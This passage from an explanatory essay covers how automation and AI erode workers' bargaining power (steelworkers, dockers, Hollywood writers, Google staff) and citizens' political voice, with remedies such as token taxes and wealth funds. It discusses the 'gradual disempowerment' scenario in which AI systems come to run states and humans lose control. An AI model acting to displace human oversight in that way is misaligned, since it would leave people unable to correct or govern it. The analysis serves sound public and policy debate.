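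Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016. They estimated rents from pay differences between industries and occupations, the pay workers lost after layoffs, and how rarely people quit. On average, automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35 percent more than their alternatives. In the groups most exposed to automation, wages fell most for people between the 70th and 95th percentiles of the group's pay, as one would expect if machines were replacing workers in the group's better jobs.

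The lost rents account for about one-fifth of the fall in exposed groups' wages relative to other workers' wages. Most of the rest came from lower demand for the work the exposed groups did. Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that automation's cost savings raised productivity by 3 percent over the period, and that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that gain.

These results assume that pay in high-rent jobs does not fall far enough to keep those jobs from being automated. The clerk with the union contract would have been better off accepting $24 and keeping the job. Rigid pay therefore puts the job at risk, but if pay is flexible, the threat of automation reduces the worker's rent.

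The study mostly concerns the automation of work done by people without degrees, and its findings may not hold for AI. So far, American employers seem to have cut back on beginners in occupations exposed to AI, even though senior staff cost more. One reason may be that employers can decide not to hire someone without having to negotiate.

### Steelworkers and the Homestead lockout

American iron mills could not run without skilled men, whose craft might take three years to learn, according to ExplorePAHistory's *Waves of Technology*. In 1876 these craftsmen formed a union, the Amalgamated Association. According to Stone (1974), in *Origins of the job structure in the steel industry*, employers paid them by the ton, at a rate that followed the market price of the metal but could not fall below an agreed minimum. Many of the craftsmen hired their own helpers. After an 1889 contract, managers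 at Andrew Carnegie's steel mill in Homestead, Pennsylvania, needed the consent of union committees to change how the mill worked.

By then, steelmaking had already made the craftsmen's skill less important. New furnaces did much of what ironworkers had done by hand and eye, and a steel mill could train a semiskilled worker in three weeks. Falling prices also made the agreed minimum rates a growing burden for employers.

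In 1892 Carnegie's manager, Henry Clay Frick, locked the union out. Workers fought off 300 armed guards, but the state sent about 8,500 troops and the company reopened the mill with strikebreakers. The union had nearly 25,000 members before the dispute and about 10,000 two years later, according to White's *Like a Penitentiary*. Employers then mechanised quickly, which Stone thinks they could not have done if the union had won.

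Stone writes that skilled steelworkers' daily earnings fell by as much as 70 percent between 1890 and 1910, while the hourly pay of unskilled men rose by about 20 percent. AFL-CIO's *1892 Homestead Strike* cites a smaller fall of one-fifth for highly skilled men at Homestead between 1892 and 1907. But their shifts grew from eight hours to twelve, which implies that their hourly pay fell by almost half.

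The union's defeat had other causes besides machinery. British steel unions also tied pay to tonnage, and they survived. *Industrial relations and uneven development*, a Harvard thesis, attributes the American defeat to large firms with several plants, whereas the British industry had more separate firms. White points out that a company with spare plants could outlast even a strike by men with crucial skills.

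### The dockers' bargain of 1960

Dockers on the American West Coast got their bargaining power less from scarce skill than from their position and organisation. One union represented the whole coast, and through repeated strikes dockers had won limits on how much they lifted and rules on how many men worked each job. In gangs of eight, four men often rested while the other four worked, according to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*.

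In 1960 the union gave up much of this control for money. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to use labour-saving machinery and to stop hiring men they didn't need. In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund paid for early retirement and guaranteed a minimum number of paid hours a week if machines reduced the work. Only men who were already fully registered could benefit, and employers could reduce their payments if the union broke the agreement by stopping work.

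Carlsson, who is critical of the deal, estimates that it saved the industry about $200 million, which would make the workers' $29 million about 15 cents for each dollar saved. More than a third of voting members opposed the deal. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a docker, argued that his generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited. The next contract dropped the guarantee of weekly hours, and the union gained little from its 1971–72 strike, the longest in the coast's history.

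Shipping containers cut the dock labour needed per ship from 11,088 hours to about 850, according to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*. Yet the number of registered West Coast dockers fell by only 10 percent between 1960 and 1970, compared with 35 percent on the East and Gulf coasts, in figures from Air Freight News. Growing traffic, including supplies for the Vietnam War, helped limit the West Coast losses, so the agreement was not the only cause.

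The West Coast longshore union is still powerful. The Pacific Maritime Association's *2025 PMA Annual Report* counts 15,759 registered workers, almost as many as in 1960, and puts average earnings at $236,271 for fully registered longshore workers paid for at least 2,000 hours. Employers have had an explicit right to automate terminals since 2008, but the Journal of Commerce (2026) reports that the union has greatly slowed automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach by pressuring the public bodies that issue building permits.

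The dockers' current contract expires in July 2028, two weeks before the Los Angeles Olympics, when a strike would be especially awkward. But their bargaining power is limited because importers can use other ports. By the employers' figures, Los Angeles and Long Beach handled about 55 percent of America's Asian imports in the early 2000s and now handle less than 40 percent.

### The Hollywood writers' terms on AI

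Screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Actors joined them, and much of the industry came to a halt. According to Michigan Public (2023), 99 percent of voting members approved the resulting contract. It barred studios from treating AI-generated text as a writer's work in order to reduce someone's pay or credit. Studios could still use AI themselves, but they could not require writers to use it and had to tell them if any material the studios supplied was AI-generated.

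In 2026 the Writers Guild of America and the studios agreed on a new contract within weeks, which Fortune (2026) contrasts with the long dispute of 2023. According to the guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, the contract keeps the earlier protections until May 2030. Studios must also notify the union if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but it has no right to a fee or a veto.

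Most minimum rates will rise by about 11 percent over the four years. The union's summary also reports that the industry has shrunk, leaving fewer jobs and more writers relying on extended health cover, though it does not attribute this to AI. The AI terms protect writers whom a studio hires but do not require it to hire anyone.

| Group | Main source of leverage | What it won | How long it lasted |
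|---|---|---|---|
| Steel craftsmen | Scarce skill and a strong union | Pay tied to prices, and a say over changes to the mill | Broken at Homestead 16 years after the union formed; no unions left in steel by 1910 |
| West Coast dockers | Position in the supply chain and a coast-wide union | Payments and guarantees for existing members | Hours guarantee ended in 1966; leverage remains strong |
| Hollywood writers | A joint refusal to write scripts | Limits on how studios use AI with hired writers | Renewed in 2026, three years after the strike |

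The writers' position is more like the steelworkers' than the dockers'. The writers' strike worked because studios needed new scripts and could get few good ones elsewhere. An AI system that wrote scripts audiences liked would remove that advantage. Organisation helped all three groups, but the dockers also controlled a place that cargo had to pass through, and few people who work on computers control anything similar.

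Even a strong union can negotiate only with its own employers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose automation harms other firms through the market for their products, as when laid-off workers buy less. A firm's own workers cannot prevent this harm by bargaining, because most of it falls outside the firm. Firms could agree to automate less, but each would profit by breaking the agreement. The remedy in the model is therefore a measure that directly changes what each firm gains from automating.

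### When experts refuse to take part

Some employees use their leverage to influence what their employer does, and a pay rise will not satisfy them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the US Defense Department used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

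The signatories made up only about 5 percent of the workforce, but many had skills that rival firms wanted. Google could have lost them quickly, and would have had trouble replacing them if other researchers had stayed away in sympathy. In November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, which it did within days.

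The Maven protest had less effect on the military than on Google, because the Defense Department continued the project with other contractors. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Unlike the writers' contract, the pledge gave employees no way to enforce it.

This leverage will shrink if AI can do the experts' work. Suppose 200 engineers are qualified for a project and 180 of them refuse to join it. The remaining 20 are too few if the project needs 50 engineers, but more than enough if AI agents reduce that number to 5. GitHub's rewrite, where agents directed mainly by one engineer wrote most of the code, suggests that some software projects are already close to that point. An AI model may also refuse a task, but its developer can retrain it.

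Employees who know about a project can tell colleagues, journalists or regulators about it, even if the employer does not need them to build it. This power depends on access to information and may outlast the power that comes from skill. It is weaker when fewer people work on a project, because there are fewer potential witnesses. The same problem arises on a larger scale when governments no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate.

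### Power without scarcity

Law and property can give people bargaining power even when their skills are common. If the law required a licensed analyst to approve every insurance claim, the employer in the earlier example could not use the machine alone. The employer's outside option would return to zero, and the analyst's pay would return to $80,000, no matter how cheap the machine became.

However, a licence does not protect its holders from competition with one another. If AI let each analyst approve ten times as many claims, employers would need only a tenth as many analysts unless business grew, and those without work would offer to work for less. Professions can respond by admitting fewer newcomers or by limiting how many cases each member may approve. Either would keep pay up but hurt customers and young people trying to enter. High pay due to a licence also gives employers more reason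 to automate whatever work the licence does not cover.

Legal liability can also give workers bargaining power. A hospital may want a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis even if a machine made it. The doctor has leverage if refusing to sign can stop a treatment and if a wrong decision could end the doctor's career. But if courts hold the hospital or the AI company responsible instead, the hospital may need insurance more than it needs the doctor.

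Ownership offers the strongest protection. If the analyst owned the business, a cheaper machine would raise the analyst's income, because no employer would keep the saving. Partners in a law firm are in this position when AI does the work of their junior staff.

Workers can also gain bargaining power by owning the material used to train AI. Hollywood studios usually own the scripts they commission, which is partly why the writers' union won only notice and talks. Book authors more often keep their copyrights. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for using pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the payment was for the piracy and did not establish a general right to be paid for training.

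All these protections depend on a government willing to create and enforce them. The handloom weavers, most of whom could not vote, petitioned for a minimum price and never got one. The West Coast dockers, who can vote and lobby, nearly won a state law in 2025 that would in effect have stopped port automation in California, but the governor vetoed it.

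## Political voice when the state no longer needs people's work

Political voice is people's ability to make a government respond to them, by voting or otherwise. A government needs money, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys, and the people who supply these can demand something in return, as workers can from an employer. Several writers fear that AI will weaken political voice by making governments less dependent on their people, even in countries where everyone keeps the vote.

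### The dependence argument

The argument has two premises. The first is that rulers respond to people whose taxes, military service, administrative work or acquiescence they need. The second is that AI could supply or replace all of these. If both are true, rulers will have less reason to respond to people as AI improves.

| What rulers need | How people can withhold it | What could remove the need |
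|---|---|---|
| Money | Working less, avoiding tax | Taxes on AI companies |
| Soldiers and police | Refusing orders, deserting | Autonomous weapons |
| Officials | Refusing to carry out a policy | AI administration |
| Acquiescence | Protest, riot, revolution | AI surveillance and policing |

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to the economy and culture as well as the state. People steer all three deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but the paper argues that much of their influence comes from the fact that none of the three has ever been able to run without them. This dependence could end without a plot. Governments would adopt AI because it cost less than officials and because rival governments were adopting it. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to write new laws and explain the old ones.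 In the worst case, the state would serve no human group, and people might not survive.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil. They argue that states and companies care about people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. A state funded by oil has little financial reason to build schools, and one funded by AI would have even less, because oil runs out and still takes some workers to extract.

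The two accounts differ over who would end up in charge. Drago and Laine mainly fear a small group of people who own or govern the machines, at least at first. Kulveit and colleagues think those people could lose control too, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing it. Drago and Laine, by contrast, propose a long list of technologies and policies. History is a better guide to Drago and Laine's fear than to the loss of control by humans altogether, because every government so far has consisted of people.

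Being needed does not guarantee people a political voice. Landowners in the American South depended on Black workers in 1900 as they had in 1880, yet southern states used literacy tests, poll taxes and similar rules to take the vote away from those workers. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. People gain a voice from being needed only if they can safely withhold what rulers need, and violence and debt made that very dangerous for Black workers.

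### Why elites extended the vote

Elites who fear a revolution may have to give up some power, because handing out money may not be enough to prevent it. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) models a rich elite ruling a poor majority that can overthrow it only in some years. The elite can promise to share its income, but it has no reason to keep the promise once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because the poor can then set taxes themselves every year.

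Suppose a poor person's income is L without any redistribution and D when the rich pay the highest tax that the government can collect. If q is the chance of a serious threat in any year, and β is the weight people give to next year's income relative to this year's, then concessions made only in dangerous years are worth as much to the poor as a steady yearly income of:

D − β(1 − q)(D − L)

Let L be £10, D be £16 and β be 0.9, and suppose a revolution would give each poor person £14 a year, after accounting for the damage it caused. If threats arise in 80 percent of years, concessions are worth £14.92 a year and the poor accept them. If threats arise in only half of all years, concessions are worth £13.30 and the poor would rather revolt. The elite then has to extend the vote, which gives the poor £16 every year. With these numbers, the poor accept concessions only if threats arise in at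 least 63 percent of years.

A constant threat of revolution can therefore lead a government to provide welfare without extending the vote, while an occasional threat leads it to extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in nineteenth-century Europe, created a welfare state before it became a democracy. Britain had weaker unions and no strong socialist party, but extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said when he introduced the first of these reforms that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". It followed two decades of riots, and there were more riots in Hyde Park shortly before the 1867 reform.

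This timing cannot rule out other causes. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss changing values, competition between elite factions and pressure from the middle class, and accept that all of them probably played some part. They think changing values mattered most for women's suffrage. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without facing a revolution, which their model would not predict.

In the model, AI could make the elite more or less likely to extend the vote. If AI made the owners of machines much richer than everyone else, the poor would gain more from a revolution, and the elite would find it harder to buy them off. But if AI made revolt hopeless in every year, the elite would neither share its income nor extend the vote. The model cannot be used to predict what would happen where everyone can already vote, because in it nobody can take the vote away once the elite has granted it. In a later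 book, Acemoglu and Robinson drop this assumption and argue that democracy becomes secure when elites have no strong reason to overthrow it.

### The Swing riots

The best evidence that machines can lead to unrest that brings political change comes from rural England. In 1830 farm workers began burning barns and smashing threshing machines, often in the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. There were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Farm labourers had earned up to half of their winter income from threshing by hand, and a horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of five.

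Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate threshing machines, then compared these locations with those of the riots. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a known machine and 13.6 percent of parishes without one. Unrest was less common near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. Machines had a stronger effect where landowners had enclosed common land, which had left labourers more dependent on wages.

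Landowners may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and the amount of heavy clay in a parish influenced whether farmers grew it. Each extra machine is associated with about 0.4 more riots in a simple comparison, and with more than 6 in the one based on soil. The lower figure is probably too low, because many machines never appeared in the sources. The higher one would be wrong if soil affected unrest in another way, such as by changing how many workers a farm hired. The evidence that machines helped cause the riots is good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

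In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck compared the number of riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies with the results of the 1831 election. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform, and Parliament passed the Reform Act the following year. Most voters owned property, so the result fits the idea that unrest frightened the better-off into sharing power. Some voters may instead have decided that the labourers had a just complaint.

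The rioters gained little. The army put down the unrest, and judges passed 252 death sentences, though the government carried out few of them. The Reform Act enlarged the electorate to only 813,000 in a country of about 24 million, and most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884. Still, the rioters influenced national politics at a time when farmers needed less of their work. People can still threaten to revolt after their skills have lost their market value, so this source of political voice could outlast the others unless governments also automate policing.

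Some governments have begun to use AI to prevent unrest. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites research showing that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases helped to prevent more of it. China also exports the technology, often to autocracies and weak democracies. Carvalho adds that elites used to fear unrest partly because it stopped factories, and that they would have less reason to fear it if factories ran without workers. He presents this as a worst case, not a forecast. Cameras can also record police abuses, and protesters can use AI to organise, but the state usually has more computing power and weapons.

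### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Governments have needed people most urgently during large wars. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxes in 20 countries over two centuries. They found that mass conscription reliably led to high taxes on the rich, while extending the vote and rising inequality did not. The top rate of US income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Countries that stayed out of the First World War raised their top rates much less.

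Scheve and Stasavage explain this more by ideas of fairness than by soldiers' bargaining power. If the state forced poor men to risk their lives while business owners profited from the war, politicians could argue that the rich owed a sacrifice too. The war also changed who could vote. In 1914 about two in five British men had no vote, and in 1918 Parliament extended it to almost all men over 21 and many women over 30.

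Drago and Laine find a similar pattern much earlier in history, citing *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, which favoured small warrior elites. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power and wealth then spread more widely.

Most rich countries stopped relying on mass armies long before AI could replace soldiers, so their experience partly tests the dependence argument. The United States ended conscription in 1973. Americans kept the vote, but the top income tax rate fell from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988. Many other things contributed to those tax cuts, including slow growth and new economic ideas. Still, the sequence suggests that when a government needs people less, they may keep their formal rights but lose some of what they won by being needed.

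### When soldiers and officials refuse

Even a ruler who needs no mass army needs some people to carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot treat its soldiers and police, or the communities they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse particular orders.

Such refusals have decided who governed. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp head of a new government. Ministry officials refused to work for him, the central bank would not release money, and a general strike shut down the city. His government collapsed within a week. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed after three days.

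One person's refusal is rarely enough to stop an order, however. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and other soldiers carried out the order.

Automation would weaken refusal here as it would at a technology company, because a ruler would need fewer people to cooperate. Suppose an illegal order requires 20 units, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 12 percent. If machines reduce the number of units to 3, the chance rises to 73 percent. A ruler can also choose 3 loyal commanders more easily than 20. In practice refusals are not independent, because soldiers watch what others do, and this also makes a large force harder to rely on once a few units have refused.

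Officials who can block a tyrant can also take bribes, favour their friends or obstruct an elected government. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI administration to be more efficient and less corrupt in many ways, which is one reason voters might welcome it. A ministry could replace thousands of caseworkers with AI to shorten queues for benefits, and the public might not notice that it had also removed people who could refuse to carry out a cruel policy.

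### Governments that live on oil

Most governments get much of their money by taxing work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise this way, as a share of national income:

maximum revenue from taxing work = s / (1 + εs)

Here, s is the labour share, and ε measures how much people cut back on taxed work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60 percent, the maximum is about 46 percent of national income. If the labour share falls to 10 percent, the maximum is less than 10 percent, and the government would have to get most of its money elsewhere.

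The closest existing cases are rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Ross suggested that low taxes and generous spending weaken people's demands for a say in government, and that oil money also pays for security forces. An oil economy can also grow without drawing people into the education and skilled jobs that help them organise.

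Comparing countries in this way can confuse cause and effect, because bad government may hold back other industries and leave a country dependent on oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals.

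In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the harm appeared only from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil, so governments gained little independence from it. The dispute is not fully settled, but this explanation complicates the comparison with AI. Irwin and colleagues warn that AI companies may move their profits to countries with low taxes. A government that lost its income tax and could not tax those profits would be short of money rather than independent of its people. Only countries that can tax AI successfully would come to resemble oil states that collect the profits from their oil.

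Governments with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014.

| Country | Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 1971 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

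Autocrats ruled both countries for most of this period. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion. Financial independence therefore did not determine how the two rulers behaved. If Eibl and Hertog are right, AI could matter more by making revolt hopeless than by funding the government.

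The small Gulf states complicate the argument further. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, who do most of the work and have almost no political voice, partly because the government can deport them and recruit others. Qatari citizens receive generous benefits and secure public jobs, although the economy needs relatively little of their labour. The ruling family can afford this because there are only a few hundred thousand citizens, but those citizens have little power to remove the family if it stops providing these benefits and jobs.

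Norway is the most encouraging example. It is still among the world's most democratic countries, even though its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that today's democracies have a better chance of staying democratic than the oil comparison first implies. However, Norway's government gets only about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and it still needs Norwegians to pay taxes, staff its ministries and serve in its army.

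### Could people keep a voice without being needed?

One objection to the dependence argument is that the vote spread while machines were taking over physical labour. If political voice depended on the value of people's work, nineteenth-century labourers should have been losing it. The usual reply is that labourers remained valuable even as their strength lost value, because factories and governments still needed their other abilities. AI would be a different test if it replaced those abilities too.

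The argument does not easily explain the political influence of pensioners. People over 65 make up about a fifth of the population in many rich countries, and few of them work or could serve in an army. Yet politicians compete for their support. Since 2011, the British government has generally promised to raise the state pension each year by inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. Pensioners' influence comes mainly from voting in large numbers, which suggests that a working democracy can protect people whose labour it does not need.

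But pensioners live among people whose work the state still needs. Workers support pensions because they expect to draw one themselves and would otherwise have to help their parents. Many voters also think that pensioners earned their benefits through decades of work and contributions. If hardly anyone worked, no group of workers would defend the rest, and people who had never had a job could not claim to have earned support through work. The example of pensioners shows that the vote can be powerful by itself, but it doesn't show that the vote could survive if the state needed nobody's work.

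Rights might also outlast the conditions that produced them. Courts, parties and the habit of obeying election results can keep working long after people have forgotten why they began. A government that tried to cancel elections would have to overcome all of them at once, and many of its own members would refuse to help. Americans kept the vote after conscription ended, as Norwegians did after their state began earning oil revenue.

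New rights and the rights of minorities have been less secure. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848. In 1850 the legislature took it away from 2.8 million of them, and in 1851 Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte ended the republic in a coup. Black voters in Louisiana lost the vote after about thirty years. In both cases the state or local landowners still needed these people's work, so a loss of economic value is not the only danger to democracy and may not be the largest in the near future.

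Drago and Laine accept that institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but they expect incentives to prevail eventually because states compete. A country that spent heavily on people who added nothing to its strength might fall behind one that spent the money on AI and weapons. They draw partly on Ian Morris's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, which connects the spread of farming with hierarchy and the growth of industry with wider freedom. Those changes took generations or longer, so they are weak evidence about the next decade. Competition also matters less to a country rich enough to support its people and still pay for AI and weapons. If AI multiplied national income tenfold, a government could support everyone at today's standard of living for about a tenth of that income.

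A government that could afford this might still choose not to do it. Evidence from oil states and conscription supports a modest version of the dependence argument, that people would have fewer ways to make a government keep its promises, but does not establish that governments would break them.

### Which remedies would restore which kind of leverage

Most proposals for keeping people's influence would restore one source of it and leave the others as they are.

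| Proposal | What it would restore | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Government revenue | The money does not depend on people's work |
| Public wealth fund | People's income | The government controls the payments |
| Widely owned shares in AI companies | People's income and a base of taxpayers | Owners rely on the state to protect their property |
| AI tools that complement workers | The need for people's work | Lasts only while people still improve the result |
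| Laws requiring human soldiers and officials | The ability to refuse | Rival states may not do the same |
| Stronger courts, legislatures and campaign-finance rules | The power of the vote | Gives rulers no new reason to need people |

A token tax is a surcharge on the use of AI models. Under the plan that Irwin and colleagues outline, a 10 percent tax on $1 of AI use would send 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer used the model. This would help countries without AI companies of their own. Cloud computing providers would check how many tokens an AI company had billed. If they could not verify the number, they would charge a standard rate based on average use or carry out a more intrusive audit.

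Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a way to pay for public services and to reduce the disempowerment of citizens. It would be better at funding services than at reducing disempowerment. A government that relied on token taxes would have much the same incentives as one that relied on oil revenue, unless people's own spending paid for most of the AI use. The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its analysts with AI would therefore pay no tax on the tokens it used, so the tax would give it no reason to keep the analysts.

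A tax on AI services might also raise little at first. If consumers spent $100 billion a year on taxable AI services, a 10 percent tax would raise $10 billion, whereas the US federal government collects around $5 trillion a year. The tax would be hard to collect from people who ran AI models on their own computers. Carvalho describes an extreme case in which a wealthy family uses its own robots to grow its food and run its household, so there are no sales or wages to tax.

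Sharing out ownership would protect people's incomes more directly. Drago and Laine suggest a public fund that holds stakes in highly automated companies and pays a fixed percentage to citizens. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, could pay each inhabitant about $9,000 a year if it distributed 3 percent of its value. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who depend on the state for their income have less power over it, and that the state would have "gained economic leverage over humans". A government could threaten to stop a protester's payments more easily than it could make an employer stop paying the protester's wages.

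Privately owned shares would be harder to take away, and the government would have to tax millions of owners instead of a few companies. Shareholders could also vote on what the companies did. But many people would sell their shares in hard times, and ownership could become concentrated again within a generation unless the law limited sales. Owning property also doesn't guarantee political power. In an essay that Kulveit and colleagues cite, Beren Millidge points out that English landowners lost influence to industrialists during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth.

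Drago and Laine put most hope in technology that makes people more useful, such as tools that let a person direct AI quickly or adapt a model to local knowledge. This would preserve people's leverage over taxes and work without relying on the state's generosity. They admit that this solution is temporary. In 2025 they cited a trend from the research group METR that implied AI would need almost seven more years to reliably complete month-long software tasks. GitHub's rewrite a year later suggests that the period in which people still add something may be shorter than Drago and Laine expected, although the project suited AI agents unusually well.

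The ability to refuse orders is the easiest kind of leverage to protect by law, because governments decide whom to employ. A country could require human approval for every use of force and spread that authority among many officers. It could also keep enough human caseworkers to prevent a few ministers from running a department alone. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to come under growing pressure as they become more expensive, especially if rival countries do without them. They therefore see limits on AI as a way to gain time and call for international agreements to make the limits last.

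Both Kulveit and colleagues, and Drago and Laine, also suggest using AI to strengthen democracy. A personal AI delegate could study proposed laws and argue for its user's interests, and AI could help courts and legislatures keep up with an executive that acts much faster than before. These ideas would make votes more effective as long as rulers accepted election results, but would do little against a ruler who didn't, unless soldiers and officials could refuse orders.

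Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a tax on AI before they lose their reasons to look after their citizens. The same reasoning applies to the other proposals, because voters can demand these measures most effectively while the state still needs their taxes and work. A constitutional right to a share of AI profits would be hard to repeal later, but it would still need judges to uphold it and officials and soldiers to obey them.
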